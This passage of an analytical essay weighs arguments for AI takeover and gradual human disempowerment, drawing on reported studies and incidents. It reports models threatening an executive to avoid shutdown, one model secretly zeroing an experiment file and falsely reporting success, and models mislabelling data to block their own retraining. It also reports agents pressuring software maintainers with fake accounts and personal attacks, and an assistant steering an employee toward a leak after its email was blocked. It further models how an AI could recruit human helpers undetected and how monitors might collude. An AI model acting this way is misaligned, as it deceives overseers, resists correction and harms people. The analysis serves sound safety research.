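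These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the results do not describe the model OpenAI released. Aiming for a high score is also different from aiming for power. A model that aimed only to please its grader would even be obedient, provided the grader always rewarded the right behaviour. Højmark and colleagues answer that graders make mistakes and are often absent, and that such a model then has no reason to do what its developers intend. At the extreme, it might try to seize control of the process that assigns rewards. Safety training may not remove the problem, because a model can pass by working out what the graders want to see. Some models recognised that the researchers were testing them and sided with users because they expected graders to reward that.

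Anthropic had tested more dramatic conflicts in 2025, using simulated companies in which models from several developers were given information that they were about to be shut down. Some threatened a fictional executive to prevent it. Critics objected that the scenarios were contrived, because the experimenters had written a story in which a threat was an obvious way out, and a model might have continued it as it would any thriller.

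Newer models do better on these tests, but the reason is uncertain. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) notes Anthropic's substantial progress on the original scenarios. It also reports that when researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representation of being in a test, the model went from making the threat in 0 percent of runs to about 7 percent. Some of its good behaviour therefore seems to have depended on recognising the test. This casts doubt on the improvement, but also on the original results, because a model that can tell it is in a story might have made its threats only for that reason.

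Lynch and colleagues also tested models from six companies for other failures. In one simulation, an AI laboratory asked a model to run an experiment that the model had earlier objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced a file with zeros so that the experiment would change nothing, then reported success. It interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Only one of the eleven other models interfered covertly, in a single run.

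Another of their experiments better separates a model's aim from other explanations for its behaviour. Claude models read records in which another Claude model had refused an order on ethical grounds, and had to label each record "compliant" or "non-compliant". The correct label was always "non-compliant". When Claude Opus 4.8 was told that developers would use records labelled "non-compliant" to train such refusals away, it gave the wrong label 74 percent of the time. The rate was only 3 percent when it was told that developers would use records labelled "compliant" to discourage the behaviour in them. The records were the same in both cases, so the expected consequence must have influenced the label. Several Claude models sometimes gave the wrong label even when they were explicitly given the option to decline.

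This is fairly good evidence that a model can favour an outcome its operator did not choose and act to bring it about. But the models were protecting what they treated as morally important, such as another model's refusal to help with mass surveillance, and many readers would sympathise. A developer who trains on false labels still loses some control over the next model, whatever the motive behind them. This conflict is far weaker than a model wanting to rule the world. It is enough for the first premise, but the conclusion seems to need something stronger.

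The rates are also weak evidence about ordinary use, because Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures and adjusted the scenarios until they found some. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has not noticed. It bases this partly on experience with earlier models and on its own tests. The report acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which would weaken that evidence.

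### Agents that hire, instruct or pressure people

The second premise is plausible because people still hold most of the passwords, sign the contracts and repair the machines. And in several documented cases, AI systems got people to do things for them or tried to.

In 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4, testers at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by Christiano, had the model try to get past a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. With the testers' help, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a visual impairment. In a more ordinary arrangement, Anthropic put a Claude model in charge of a small shop in its office. The model could pay people from Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the project, to restock the shelves.

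In 2026, an AI agent known as MJ Rathbun offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing graphs, and a volunteer who maintains the program rejected it. Lynch and colleagues recount that the agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing his decision.

In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had left its internet connection on and switched off its cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts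 to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that this caused no real-world harm.

Mythos 5 may not have understood that the maintainer was real. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI was at first unsure to what extent the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then recreated the exercise in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its grounds were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. So confusion about what was real is at best a partial excuse. Other companies' models showed a similar but weaker pattern.

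XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) adds that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models were aware of being tested. According to The Record, AISI accepted that its own choices had "to some degree" enabled the incident.

| Case | Who set the goal | Who decided to involve people |
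|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and the puzzle | The testers | The testers, at least in part |
| The office shop | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Anthropic and Andon Labs |
| MJ Rathbun | Presumably whoever set the agent up to contribute code | Apparently the agent |
| Mythos 5 | The testers | The agent |

None of these systems seems to have chosen its final goal, so the cases support the premise about acting through people much better than the premise about aims. They also show that a system can mistreat people while pursuing an ordinary goal that someone else gave it. Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve some data, and the maintainer happened to be an obstacle to one way of doing so.

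The second premise may have the order of events wrong. A system skilled enough at hacking might not need anyone's cooperation, and then persuasion would hardly matter. That would weaken the argument but wouldn't make a takeover less worrying. A more reassuring objection is that a system that needs people is vulnerable, because they can refuse to work for it. But they can refuse only if they know whom they are working for. If a system recruited enough helpers by email, its soldiers, engineers and accountants would all be human, and from outside it might look as if one group of people had gained power over the rest.

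### How much help a takeover would need

Barnes doubts that AI can easily persuade people, mainly because our ancestors evolved among others who stood to gain by manipulating them, and those who gave in to any clever stranger would have fared badly. Experiments partly support her view. AI was more persuasive than expert persuaders, but most of the change in opinion faded within months.

She also thought that the main limit on persuasion today is the time one person can spend on another. An AI companion or assistant has plenty of time. It does not need to convert anyone permanently in one conversation if the person keeps coming back, and it can gain trust by being useful. Binder's account of honest deals would also apply, since helpers need not share a system's aims if they benefit from working with it.

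A system may also need to persuade only a few people. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a forum post, argues that heads of AI companies would be obvious targets, and unusually easy to persuade because their careers select for people who expect AI to turn out well. This is speculation about personalities, and a company's head usually has colleagues, rivals and lawyers who would object to a strange order. But the argument does show why average effects on thousands of voters are a poor guide to this premise.

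Approaching individuals has a cost that surveys do not measure, which is that someone may raise the alarm. Suppose a system approaches one employee after another. Each agrees to help with probability *a*, reports the approach with probability *r*, or declines and keeps quiet. The system stops when someone agrees or reports it. If it can approach as many people as it likes, its chance of finding a helper first is:

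*a* / (*a* + *r*)

If 1 percent of employees agree to help an AI system and 5 percent report the approach, the system has a 1 in 6 chance of finding a helper before someone reports it. If it needs three helpers, the chance falls to about 0.5 percent. But if only 0.1 percent report the approach, the chance of finding three helpers is about 75 percent, even though people are no easier to persuade. A takeover of this kind would therefore depend at least as much on making requests seem harmless as on making them persuasive. The calculation assumes that employees act independently, but colleagues talk to one another and might realise that they had received the same odd request.

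One simulation by Lynch and colleagues shows what a harmless-looking approach might be like. Claude Opus 4.5 played Atlas, an assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic whose instructions were to "do the right thing, even when it's hard". Atlas found that the company was about to publish a safety result that seemed to greatly overstate how secure a new model was. It complained to its superiors, who replied that they had considered the matter and were confident in the result. After the launch, a colleague resigned and the evidence disappeared from a shared drive. Atlas tried to email outside auditors, but the company's system blocked the message.

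Atlas then turned to Jenny, a frightened junior researcher. It gave her files she would not otherwise have found, explained that a human could post in a channel where it could not, and told her when outside researchers began asking about the result. It also warned her about the risk to her job and said it was not asking her to be a whistleblower. Eventually she asked it to help her write an innocent-sounding question, and she posted it.

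The instructions gave Atlas the general aim of doing right, but Atlas itself came up with the idea of working through Jenny, since the AI model that played the human characters was told never to suggest a leak. Most of Atlas's messages to Jenny were reasonable individually, and Lynch and colleagues could not build a reliable automatic check for this kind of coaching. Another AI model wrote Jenny's replies, so the simulation is weak evidence of how a real person in her position would react.

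### Whether people would notice

Narayanan and Kapoor expect audits, monitoring and restricted access to keep people in control. These measures worked in the Atlas simulation insofar as the system could not send the email itself. They would also make any real system's task harder, because it would have to get past several independent checks for a long time, and a single failure might expose it.

The checks may not be independent if companies use AI models to carry them out. Lynch and colleagues point out that a research agent might sabotage an experiment it objects to, and that the model reviewing its work might share the objection and not report the sabotage. The mislabelling experiments provide evidence for this concern, at least for models from the same family. Monitors from different developers should help, because other companies' models mislabelled Claude's refusals far less often,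 although they might miss other problems.

Hinton compares people who supervise a much more intelligent system to a five-year-old child supervising a tough adult. But people have some advantages that the child lacks, because they can test the system's behaviour in thousands of simulations and examine what is going on inside it. People also often control experts who know more than they do, as politicians control generals and engineers. However, neither the experts nor the politicians could win a war against everyone else, and the experts need the salary and protection that society gives them. The two sides in the debate about gradual disempowerment are also divided over whether an AI system would stay dependent on people in the same way.

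### Gradual disempowerment, in premises

Jan Kulveit and colleagues introduced the term in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which argues that even incremental progress in AI could end in an existential catastrophe, with no sudden leap in ability and no hostile system. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes this as an unintentional risk that many systems produce together. The argument goes roughly like this:

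1. Institutions serve people largely because they depend on people's work, money and consent.
2. AI systems will become better and cheaper than people at most of the work, including making decisions.
3. Competition will punish institutions that keep relying on people.
4. Institutions that no longer depend on people will gradually stop serving them.
5. People will not manage to reverse this before they have lost the power to do so.
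6. So people could permanently lose their influence over the world they live in.

An assistant that does exactly what its user asks does not prevent this. Suppose several haulage companies use AI systems that recommend prices, routes and which depots to close. The systems do what the companies ask, and their advice is excellent. At first, every company's managers overrule some of it because they want to keep depots open in towns that have few other jobs. A delivery that sells for €100 then costs the company €96, but would cost €93 if the managers followed all the advice.

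One company starts to follow all the advice and cuts its price to €98. The rest have to match the price or lose customers, and one after another they stop overruling the advice too. Competition continues until those that follow it earn their old profit again:

| Stage | Price | Profit per delivery with overruling | Profit per delivery without overruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every company overrules some advice | €100 | €4 | €7 |
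| One company stops and cuts its price | €98 | €2 | €5 |
| All the rivals have stopped | €97 | €1 | €4 |

The companies end up with the €4 they earned at the start, and the depots are gone. Managers can still overrule the advice, but doing so would now cost their company three quarters of its profit, and a bad year could then ruin the company. The managers' opinions about the depots haven't changed, but their wish to protect those towns no longer affects what happens to them. The change is not simply harmful, since nobody deceived anyone and customers pay €3 less.

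Competition closed depots long before AI, but the companies still needed drivers, who could strike, and managers, who could argue for the depots. With AI, the same pressure could for the first time remove people from nearly every role at once. Kulveit and colleagues extend this reasoning to governments. A state that relies on software for its administration and on machines for its defence has less reason to fear a strike by clerks or a mutiny. If it taxes AI companies instead of wages, it also depends less on its citizens' prosperity. Competition with other states discourages it from slowing down.

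### The case against gradual disempowerment

The first premise may exaggerate how much people's usefulness matters to institutions. Pensioners produce little that governments need, yet politicians court them because they vote. One reply is that voting rights depend on people the state cannot do without. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens' taxes less and are often cited as a warning. Norway is a counterexample, but it was already a democracy when it found oil. Institutions can therefore outlive the dependence that helped create them, at least for some decades. But Norway still needs soldiers, teachers and taxpayers, and there is no known democracy that needs none of them.

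Economists' standard answer to the premise about work is that even if AI were better at everything, people would still have a comparative advantage in the tasks where they fall behind least, so it would pay to employ them for those. That is correct, but it doesn't guarantee a decent wage. If a computer can do an hour of bookkeeping for 50 cents, no company will pay a bookkeeper much more than that. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes a path on which people can no longer earn enough to cover their basic needs, and suggests that much of the remedy would be to make sure those needs are met. Regular payments from the state could do this, but they would make people dependent on the state without giving it any reason to need them.

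Competition is easier to restrain than the third premise suggests. A law that made all haulage companies keep certain depots open would raise everyone's costs equally, and prices could return to €100. Societies already stop companies from competing through child labour or unsafe lorries. This works within one country, but companies abroad could still follow all the advice, and a government might hesitate to burden its own companies. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread. If they are right, lawmakers have time to react, but a change over a few years might outpace them.

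Perhaps the most serious objection is to the fourth premise. If AI systems are loyal, people could use them to protect their own interests. An assistant could warn the residents of a depot town about a closure years in advance, and help them organise and draft a law to keep the depot open. The haulage companies might even prefer such a law, since they earn €4 per delivery with or without it. People could also own shares in the companies that use AI and live on the profits.

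Those who worry about gradual disempowerment can answer that AI systems can each be loyal to their customer without the customers agreeing with one another. Every system in the example was loyal, and for each company the best advice was to stop keeping the depots open. Many people own no shares, and shares protect their owners only while the state enforces property rights. These answers show that loyal systems don't guarantee human control, but not that they would fail to preserve it. AI might make it easier to compete, easier to reach agreements, or both, and nobody knows which effect would be larger.

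*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that otherwise different accounts of gradual disempowerment all assume that technological progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption may be wrong. People who lose their jobs buy less, so companies may have less reason to invest. They would also vote, protest and strike while they still had some power, and a slow process would give them more time to do this than a sudden takeover.

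A defender could reply that companies can sell to one another and to governments, and that progress might slow without stopping. People may also fail to resist because they enjoy the benefits at each step, as the haulage customers enjoy lower prices. Kulveit and colleagues think people could still prevent the outcome with better data, regulation and international cooperation, and by finding ways to strengthen human influence. Their argument is therefore best read as a claim about what happens if nobody makes that effort. The fifth premise, that people will fail, has the least evidence.

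Whether the result would be a catastrophe is also debatable. People might live long and comfortable lives in a world run by systems that treat them well, but their comfort would last only as long as the systems, or whoever controlled them, continued to provide it. Oberman measures the same loss of a guarantee for a single user, though an individual can at least look for another adviser.

People might not lose control on any particular day. Kokotajlo suggested in 2020 that the loss might take several years and might even have begun already. Whether people can stop relying on AI would be a better sign of it than how much work they delegate. Suppose a haulage company follows an AI's advice. If the company can afford to return to its old methods, the AI is only a good adviser. But if returning would bankrupt the company, and no government can change the rules for its competitors, the managers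 no longer have control, even though they still have the right to overrule the advice.
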